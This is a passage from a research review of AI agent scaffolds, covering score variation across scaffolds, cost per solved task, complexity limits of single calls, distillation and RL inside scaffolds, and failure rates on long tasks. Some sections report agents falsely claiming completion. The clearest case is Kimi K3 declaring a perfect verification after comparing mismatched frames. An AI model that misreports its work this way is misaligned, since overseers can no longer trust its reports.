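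These faults best explain many of the large gaps. They depend on how the model tends to behave, so the same scaffold can be excellent for one model and poor for another. When a model doesn't trigger them, its scores with two good scaffolds usually differ by a few points.

### Are weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold?

Many researchers think weaker models depend more on their scaffold. This is plausible, since a strong model can check its work and recover from errors without being told to, while a weak one needs the scaffold to make it do so.

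The best evidence that the scaffold matters comes from very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in it and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. In the others, 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the agent had at least an hour and a half. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and work, and rejects the model's claim that it has finished if they don't. Turning off most of these checks lowered scores by 0.152 on tasks that Wang and Huang hadn't used when designing the scaffold.

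*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over a wider range, running ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 everyday work tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen.

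Older results on SWE-bench Verified also support this. Hu and colleagues reported that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Guo and colleagues reported a lead of only 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

Strong models can also depend heavily on the scaffold, sometimes more than weaker ones. On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score of any model, but its score also varied the most between scaffolds, by 0.225. The less capable GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score differed by 27 points between scaffolds, while the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the five models, differed by 6. Ma and colleagues' scaffold also raised the score of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld by almost 15 points.

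Part of the conflict arises because very low and very high scores have little room to vary. DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than six of the 63 tasks, and a model that solves nearly all of them will also look insensitive to its scaffold. The choice of score matters too. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed without any error differed by 9 points.

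The claim is probably right for models that quit early or can't use their tools properly, since a scaffold can make up for both weaknesses. It is a poor rule for strong models, which need less help, though a hanging command or an unfamiliar editing tool can still stop them.

### The cost of a solved task

Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in success. The useful measure is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra in PI cost $4.66 per attempt and solved 60.3% of the tasks, so each solved task cost about $7.70. The same model in DeepSeek Harness cost $19.94 per attempt and solved 52.4%, so each solved task cost about $38. Claude Opus 5 in PI cost about $67 per solved task.

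Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report the most extreme difference. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list as one likely cause. Goose's figure for one of the models implies only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a scaffold that sends instructions and earlier messages with every call.

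Liu and Han avoided this problem by pricing each run's recorded tokens at the model company's rates. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. A scaffold that sends little text per step can still be the most expensive if the model takes many more steps.

A scaffold that costs more to run doesn't reliably make a better agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one scaffold in *Harness-Bench* cost almost three times as much as another and completed fewer tasks without error. Liu and Han also cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in the score.

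Vats and Golev found that each scaffold failed in its own way, whichever model it used. Goose tended to give up, OpenHands tended to submit plausible but wrong solutions or run out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore need very different amounts of checking.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of scaffolds should keep everything else the same: the exact model version and its reasoning effort, the tasks and starting files, internet access, and scoring. Researchers also need to check that each scaffold is properly connected and run every combination more than once.

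Token and time budgets are harder to handle, because the rule for when to stop is part of the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs each scaffold as released, which is the right test for someone choosing a product. To find out whether a particular design is better, researchers should give every scaffold the same token and time limits, or show how success changes as those limits grow, as METR did.

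A comparison also needs several models. Yao, Tan and colleagues measure how well a model $m$ suits a scaffold $h$ with

$$I_{mh} = \bar{Q}_{mh} - \bar{Q}_{m\cdot} - \bar{Q}_{\cdot h} + \bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot},$$

where $\bar{Q}_{mh}$ is the average score of the pair, $\bar{Q}_{m\cdot}$ is the model's average over all scaffolds, $\bar{Q}_{\cdot h}$ is the scaffold's average over all models, and $\bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the average of everything. If models and scaffolds simply added their separate strengths, $I_{mh}$ would be zero. In their results, Kimi K3 averages 66.0, Claude Code averages 65.9 and the overall average is 65.0, so one would expect about 67 from the two together. They scored 60.0, which makes $I_{mh}$ about −7. A test with only Kimi would have made Claude Code look like a bad scaffold.

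### Where the limit seems to lie

When a model's results vary widely between scaffolds, it can do more than its worst result suggests. Claude Opus 5 solved at least 17 tasks in OpenHands that it failed in PI, so a lack of ability can't fully explain those failures. But better scaffolds have so far closed only part of the gap between weak and strong models. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most six tasks with any of the four scaffolds, while GPT-6 Astra solved at least 31 with each.

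Choosing more carefully among existing scaffolds would also gain little. When Yao, Tan and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model instead of using one for all, the share of new tasks completed without error rose by less than 3 percentage points. Once a strong model has a good scaffold, the model itself therefore seems to be the main limit on performance, though Ma and colleagues' results suggest that new kinds of scaffold could still substantially improve results on long tasks.

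Li, Zhou and colleagues also examined 192 moments in matched runs when an agent received a sign that something had gone wrong. The agents most often diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The researchers concluded that the outcome often depended mainly on whether the scaffold reported the failure in a usable form. The agents mostly acted sensibly once they had this information. This early evidence fits the view that poor information about the world limits them more than poor choices do.

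Other failures fit that view less well. Li, Zhou and colleagues also read the records of 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a simulated game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. The agent repaired its design until few differences remained. It then compared its own prediction for frame 60 with the console's output at frame 40, found no differences, and declared the match perfect. When the scaffold asked it to check again, it repeated the same comparison.

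## Can a scaffold compute what the model inside it cannot?

A model can fail at a problem because its training didn't teach it the solution, or because no training could enable a network of its size and design to carry out the computation. Representational capacity is the range of computations that a network of a given size and design can carry out with the right training. The term doesn't refer to how accurately a model represents the state of the world.

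A single call has limited capacity because the network has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes the whole prompt at once and passes its results to the next. A longer prompt gives every layer more to do but adds no layers, so only a fixed number of steps can build on one another before the next token appears. A scaffold can call the model repeatedly and store the results in between. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves, under a widely believed assumption, that this lets a very simple scaffold solve a problem that the model can't solve in one call. The paper concludes that training a model of the same size on the scaffold's records can't give it the same power.

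### A path through six nodes

The central example is finding a path through a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way connections (edges). If the nodes are S, A, B, C, D and T, and the edges are S→A, S→B, B→C, C→B, C→T and D→T, the task is to decide whether you can get from S to T.

The scaffold runs a breadth-first search and uses the model only to check whether there is an edge from one given node to another. It keeps a list of visited nodes and a frontier, the nodes reached in the last round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible edge from a frontier node to an unvisited node.

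| Round | Frontier | Questions | New nodes | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 5 | A, B | S, A, B |
| 2 | A, B | 6 | C | S, A, B, C |
| 3 | C | 2 | T | S, A, B, C, T |
| 4 | T | 1 | none | S, A, B, C, T |

The frontier is now empty and T is on the visited list, so the answer is yes, after 14 questions. D is not on the list because no edge leads to it. The list also stops the search from looping. If the edge from C to T didn't exist, a search without the list would go back and forth between B and C forever.

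For $N$ nodes, the scaffold sends the model at most $N^2$ questions, and its lists use about $3N$ bits. Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the full table of edges in one go. That is easy for six nodes, but paths can get longer as the graph grows, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

The model in this example has a perfect world model for single steps, since it can always determine whether a move is possible. But on a large graph, it can't determine in one call whether A or B is the better first move, because that depends on where all the later moves lead. So an agent can predict every immediate consequence correctly and still misjudge the value of its actions.

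### The theorem

The proof treats a transformer, the type of network inside almost all chat models, as a circuit made of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what is known about such circuits. The theorem needs three classes of problems:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length $n$ (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, but not $2^n$).
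- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Circuits in AC0 provably can't compute a majority.
- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory, proportional to $\log n$, if it may guess. To find a path, such a program remembers only its current node and a step count, and guesses the next node. The answer is yes if some series of guesses reaches T.

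Looking up an edge is in AC0. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when there is an edge from $i$ to $j$, a circuit can compare the nodes in the question, $u$ and $v$, with every pair at once:

$$E(A,u,v) = \bigvee_{i,j} \big(A_{ij} \wedge [u=i] \wedge [v=j]\big).$$

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by small, constant-depth circuits with majority gates. To prove this, researchers replace each layer with a small circuit and stack the circuits. The stack has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. It needs majority gates because attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, averages many numbers.

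Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, because every other problem in NL can be rewritten as a path problem. The guessing program's possible memory contents become the nodes, and its legal moves become the edges. So if a TC0 circuit could find paths, TC0 would contain all of NL. Most experts think it doesn't, but nobody had proved this when Gai and colleagues wrote in October 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

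The theorem assumes $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$. Writing STCON for the path problem, it states that

$$E \in \mathsf{AC}^0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{STCON} \notin \mathrm{CoT}_{T(n)}(\Sigma, \mathsf{TC}^0), \qquad T(n) = \lceil c \log_2(n+1) \rceil.$$

$\mathrm{CoT}_{T(n)}(\Sigma, \mathsf{TC}^0)$ covers models that may write up to $T(n)$ tokens of reasoning from a fixed vocabulary $\Sigma$ before they answer, where a TC0 circuit can compute each token. The constant $c$ can be any whole number. The scaffold answers correctly on every graph using only trivial lookups, while no single model with a fixed number of layers and short written reasoning can do so.

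Short reasoning doesn't help because one circuit can check every possible short text in parallel. The number of possible texts of $T(n)$ tokens grows only polynomially with $n$, and checking them all takes just two extra levels of gates. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so with $c = 10$ the model gets about 200 reasoning tokens, and doubling the input adds only ten more.

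### Training a model on the scaffold's records

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do a scaffold's work by itself. They put a transformer with two layers and 0.68 million parameters into a scaffold, which they call the teacher. They recorded the teacher's runs and trained a student of the same size to write out the whole record, including the search steps.

One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, with every bracket properly closed. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar version, which resembled the training data, and an unfamiliar one, which had different bracket frequencies or, in Sokoban, longer solutions.

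One scaffold worked by backtracking. After each step the model proposed, a verifier estimated how likely the model was to finish correctly from there. If the estimate fell from 80% to 20%, for example, the scaffold undid the step with a probability of 75%. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A* search. It kept a list of positions and always continued from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and distance from box to target. From each position, it considered only the two moves that the model rated most likely.

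Students that learned only from the records did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of records and ordinary solutions stayed close to its level, well below the teacher's. Training on twenty times as many records barely helped, and neither did longer training or records of harder puzzles.

Three other changes did help:

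1. **Larger students.** On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but none of them closed it.
2. **A simpler scaffold.** Here the scaffold deleted the last four brackets whenever a verifier spotted a mistake. A same-size student got 97.0% of the familiar strings right, compared with 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. On unfamiliar strings it was 67.7% against 87.3%, and the original model already managed 65.0%.
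3. **Longer reasoning.** A three-layer model solved arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, after training that taught it to write out only the first few steps or nearly all of them. It matched the scaffold only when it wrote at least 19 of the 20.

The next experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on competition mathematics with its long reasoning mode switched off. The scaffold arranged the calls in a tree. At the bottom, the model wrote independent solutions. In each call higher up, it read several solutions and wrote a new one, until a single answer was left. With four branches at each of three levels, this takes $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ calls.

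The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with 85 calls. The student, which wrote everything in a single pass, never solved much more than 36%. It recovered most of the benefit of small trees, but its accuracy fell sharply on trees with three levels. Updating more of its weights added about two percentage points. A student with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion outperformed the teacher.

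### How far the result reaches

These experiments fit the theorem less well than they appear to, because the theorem is about models that write very little before they answer, and the bracket and Sokoban students wrote out entire searches. Their failure must have other causes, such as their small size or the difficulty of learning from the records. The backtracking teacher also had information that the student lacked. One version of its verifier ran a complete search to check whether the Sokoban puzzle was still solvable, and no student could use that verifier.

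The mathematics result has similar problems. A record of 85 calls contains 85 solutions, so length alone could explain why the student collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter model is also better at mathematics than a smaller model to begin with, so it can outperform the smaller model's scaffold without learning what the scaffold does.

Gai and colleagues ran into the length problem with QED-Nano, a small model that other researchers had trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls gave it no clear benefit. A tree of 40 calls clearly helped, but its record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window, so they couldn't have trained a student on it.

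The theorem also compares a scaffold that makes up to $N^2$ calls with a single call that does a short piece of reasoning, and the scaffold does far more computation. The breadth-first search would work just as well with a lookup table in place of the model. Scaffolds need a model when nobody can list the edges in advance, for example when an edge means that one line of a proof follows from another.

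The most important limit is that today's strongest models write thousands of tokens before they answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that, with an idealised form of attention, transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Breadth-first search is one of these, so a model could write out the table above round by round, using its own text as the frontier and the visited list. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can imitate a circuit with as many gates as the transformer writes tokens. Both proofs establish only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

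Written reasoning gets around the limit on depth in much the same way as a scaffold does, because each new token takes another pass through the network, with the earlier text as memory. But a scaffold's program keeps its lists without errors, while a model that keeps its own can miss a node or visit it twice.

Even without reasoning, the number of layers a network needs grows only very slowly with the size of the graph. The network could first find all pairs of nodes at most two edges apart, then use these to find all pairs at most four apart, then eight, and so on. Twenty such rounds are enough for a million nodes.

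The scaffold's advantage also depends on reliable single steps. The theorem assumes that the model answers every question about an edge correctly. If the model were right 99% of the time, all 14 answers in the example would be correct about 87% of the time. A graph with a thousand nodes can take up to a million questions, and a single wrong "yes" can make the scaffold report a path that doesn't exist.

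Finally, the scaffold must be able to write down the state of the problem. Nodes in a graph have names, so the scaffold can easily recognise one it has already visited. This is harder for an agent repairing a large program, because it has no list of all possible versions of the code, and two versions that look different may behave identically.

### Moving a scaffold's work into the weights

Other researchers have moved much of a scaffold's benefit into a model of the same size. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used Qwen3-8B with a scaffold that asks first for a plan and then for a solution. The model being trained, called the student, wrote an answer without the scaffold's help. A frozen copy of the original model, given the scaffold's plan, then rated every possible next token at each point in that answer, and training moved the student's probabilities towards these ratings.

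The scaffold raised the untrained model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 25.6% to 43.5%. After training, the model solved 69.5% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts without the scaffold and 69.1% with it, so the scaffold no longer helped. For predicting types of chemical reaction, putting the scaffold back lowered the trained model's accuracy from 90.8% to 83.6%.

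This result doesn't contradict the theorem. The student could write up to 8,192 tokens, and its scaffold made only two calls. In training, the plans were also based on the correct solutions, which the scaffold doesn't have in normal use. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a scaffold reached 66.6%, so the scaffold itself added about three points.

The student can also learn slightly odd behavior. In another task, predicting criminal charges, the scaffold looked up similar past cases. After training, the model no longer had access to these cases, but it still cited a specific earlier case as evidence in almost all of the 40 answers sampled at each late stage.

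Yang, Chai and Wen (*Harness Annealing*, 2026) did something similar with agents that answer questions about large codebases. Their full scaffold kept a record of progress, guided the agent through fixed stages and checked its draft answers. They trained models on examples from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, and rewrote the examples so that the models being trained had to make many of the scaffold's decisions themselves. They also withdrew the scaffold's support one kind at a time.

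After the first round of training, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 75.7 out of 100 with the full scaffold and 72.0 with tools alone. After two more rounds, it scored 77.0 with tools alone. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the later rounds added less than half a point on the same test. The rewriting seems to have been essential, since smaller models that learned from the unedited records scored between 17 and 32 with tools alone, down from 60 before any training. However, each model had only one training run, and the two methods also differed in the amount of training.

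*SkillScaffold* (2026) uses a scaffold that adds temporary written advice during reinforcement learning, mainly when the model keeps failing. On practice tasks that at first needed the advice, the model's success rate without it later rose by 17 to 65 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. More practice alone would probably have produced some of that gain.

So a model can learn to track its progress, plan and check drafts, at least on tasks of moderate length, but it can't learn the result of a test that nobody has run yet. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish the scaffold's way of reasoning, which training can transfer, from live access to tools, which it can't. The agents of Yang, Chai and Wen also kept their tools and the basic loop.

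### Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold

Developers can keep the scaffold and train the model to work well in it. This used to be awkward because they had to rebuild the scaffold inside the training software. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing a relay between an unmodified scaffold and the model to record exactly which tokens the model produces. Hidden tests on the repaired code provide the score for reinforcement learning. *LEGO-RL* (2026) works similarly.

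Xu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four scaffolds on 293 programming tasks, with 16 attempts per task. They then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold it was trained in.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
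| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

After training, the model solved 113 more of the 500 tasks in Codex and three more in Qwen Code, where the gain could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain to Codex's unfamiliar tool formats. This seems right, because the untrained model could already fix about a third of the bugs in two other scaffolds, so it can't have lacked the programming ability. Training mostly taught it how to use Codex, and the trained model still solved fewer tasks there than the untrained model did in Pi or Qwen Code.

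This may make the model depend more on the scaffold, which is almost the opposite of moving the scaffold's benefit into the weights. Xu and colleagues didn't test the trained models in other scaffolds, so their results can't show whether this happened. Kim, Choi and colleagues found signs of such dependence in the household game ALFWorld (*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, 2026). They trained models under a minimal scaffold and under richer ones that also listed the actions currently possible or explained the tools in detail.

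With one common training method, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the minimal scaffold and then switched to the richest one scored 22.5 points lower than a model trained with the richest scaffold from the start. When the researchers renamed the tools and combined some of them, the model trained with the minimal scaffold succeeded in only 2.7% of tasks. The same model without this training succeeded in 13.5%, so the training had made it worse at adapting. Models trained with the richest scaffold performed much better with the new tools, probably because they had learned to rely on the descriptions in the prompt.

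Based on the failures they examined, Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest training the model to choose a check that matches the task and to fill in every required part of a tool call. The scaffold sent a general reminder to recheck the work in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 command-line tasks, but the reminder didn't determine the outcome in any of the matched runs they read. For commands that never return, adding a time limit to the scaffold is much cheaper than training.

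## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If one mistake is enough to ruin the result, even a very reliable agent will fail once the task is long enough. This explains a lot, but it leaves out that agents can repair some mistakes and that their error rate can change during a task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find how many steps it can complete at a success rate $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

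$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Here $p$ is the agent's step accuracy, the share of single steps at which it acts correctly.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is roughly $-(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it would let the agent do tasks twice as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) therefore argues that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Whether the formula supports optimism or pessimism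 depends on whether you expect $p$ to keep improving.

### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. Ord counted minutes of human working time instead of steps, and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

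$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

$S(t)$ is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and the half-life $T_{50}$ is METR's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. This suggested to Ord that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

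The half-life model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Setting $S(t)$ to 80% gives $t = 0.322\,T_{50}$, so every agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the ratio was about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR publishes both horizons, and on its enlarged task set newer models mostly fit the prediction worse:

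| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from it | 80% horizon reported | Ratio of reported horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 39 min | 24 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
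| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min | 6.3 |

Part of the discrepancy arises because METR reads both horizons off a fitted curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 50% horizon fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would drop from 10.3 to about 3.3, so the table alone isn't enough to refute the half-life model.

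A constant hazard is harder to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models. If the hazard were constant, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of 30-minute ones.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

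$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. With $k = 0.6$, the 50% horizon should be 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which matches most of the table much more closely.

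A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard never changes within any task, so the curve alone doesn't show that an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Suppose half of all tasks consist of steps that an agent gets right 90% of the time, and the other half of steps that it gets right 99.9% of the time. It completes 67% of the ten-step tasks and 45% of the hundred-step tasks. If all tasks were equally hard per step, a 67% success rate at ten steps would imply less than 2% at a hundred. The average falls slowly because nearly all the successes at a hundred steps are on easy tasks.

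Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. A mixture of people could similarly explain why human success falls even more slowly, with an estimated $k$ of 0.37. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, having halved the rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

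Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, the same curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More tasks or a better fit therefore won't resolve this ambiguity.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models the decline without assuming a chain of steps. It treats a task as an opponent with a rating, as in chess. An agent with score $h$ beats a task with score $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$, and longer tasks have higher scores. This model fits METR's data about as well as the half-life model, and it predicts that the 50% horizon is exactly four times the 80% horizon. Since the decline may not involve a chain of steps, Ord's inference about poor recovery needs evidence from within tasks.

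### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no recall of facts from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If *apple* is 17 and *bread* is −40, the correct total is 17 after *apple* and −23 after *bread*.

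The first test covered seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These were fairly small models even in 2025, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns.

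With a constant error rate, this would imply a step accuracy of about 95% or less, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn. The models got less accurate as they went along. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a score that counts a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a mistake on turn 5 doesn't automatically make turn 6 count as a mistake.

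Later turns could be harder because the text grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone hurt performance somewhat. Much larger models of the time, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with a correct history, but even they did worse as more wrong answers were inserted into it. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

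This is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Their evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. They read descriptions of failed attempts and estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that keeps making the same mistake may be imitating its earlier errors, or it may have had one false belief throughout.

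### What reasoning changed

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was more of a fresh start, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

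Asking ordinary models to reason in writing did not remove the effect, and neither did telling models to check their previous total on every turn. With these checks, Gemma3 models did better at first, but their context windows filled sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked much better. This method suits the task because the latest total contains everything that matters about the past, but few real tasks are like this.

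Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. No model managed more than six without reasoning. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%. All these models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

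Later experiments confirm that success can fall with length even when a model reasons and the task is simple. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. Of three possible curves for the decline, $p^n$ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. How steeply success fell depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

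### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested whether a model does the same steps equally well when they are part of a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, with both numbers taken from lists in the prompt. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

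In the first experiment, 697 of 800 attempts at the short version got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 of 800 at the long version, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. The same thing happened with three more sets of chains, including one for a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at lengths of 48 and 96. The difference for that model was 31.5 points, though some of its attempts at the long version gave no readable answer.

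The simple formula can't account for this because it assumes that $p$ doesn't depend on $n$. In one experiment, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24, but 13.4% of the time when the task continued to step 48. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Longer lists also led to longer reasoning, and Zhao could not tell whether the model had trouble finding the right number or keeping track of a longer calculation.

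Errors also became more frequent within an attempt. If each chain had a constant error rate, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be the square of the chance of getting through the first 24. In the first experiment, the actual success rate was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. Ord inferred the opposite from METR's data, that the risk of failure falls during an attempt, although a short arithmetic puzzle is very different from a day of software engineering.

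Zhao also reanalysed METR's own data, using the repeated attempts at each task. If an agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task, differences between tasks explain more of the curve, so there is less reason to think that the hazard falls within each task. For nine of ten leading models on METR's current task set, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on, the estimates did not clearly point to a rising hazard for any of the ten. The estimates also assume that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

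### Recovery, clusters and hard steps

The formula $p^n$ treats every mistake as final. In software work, a failing test often reveals a mistake while the agent can still fix it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and tests catch 90% of those mistakes immediately, so the agent fixes them. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an unfixed mistake, and the agent's 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, as if its step accuracy had improved to 99.9%.

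An agent may also find a mistake much later. Say it introduces a fault with probability 1% at each step when everything is in order, and finds and repairs the fault with probability 10% at each step when something is wrong. If $q$ is the chance that everything is in order, new faults and repairs balance when

$$0.01\,q = 0.10\,(1-q),$$

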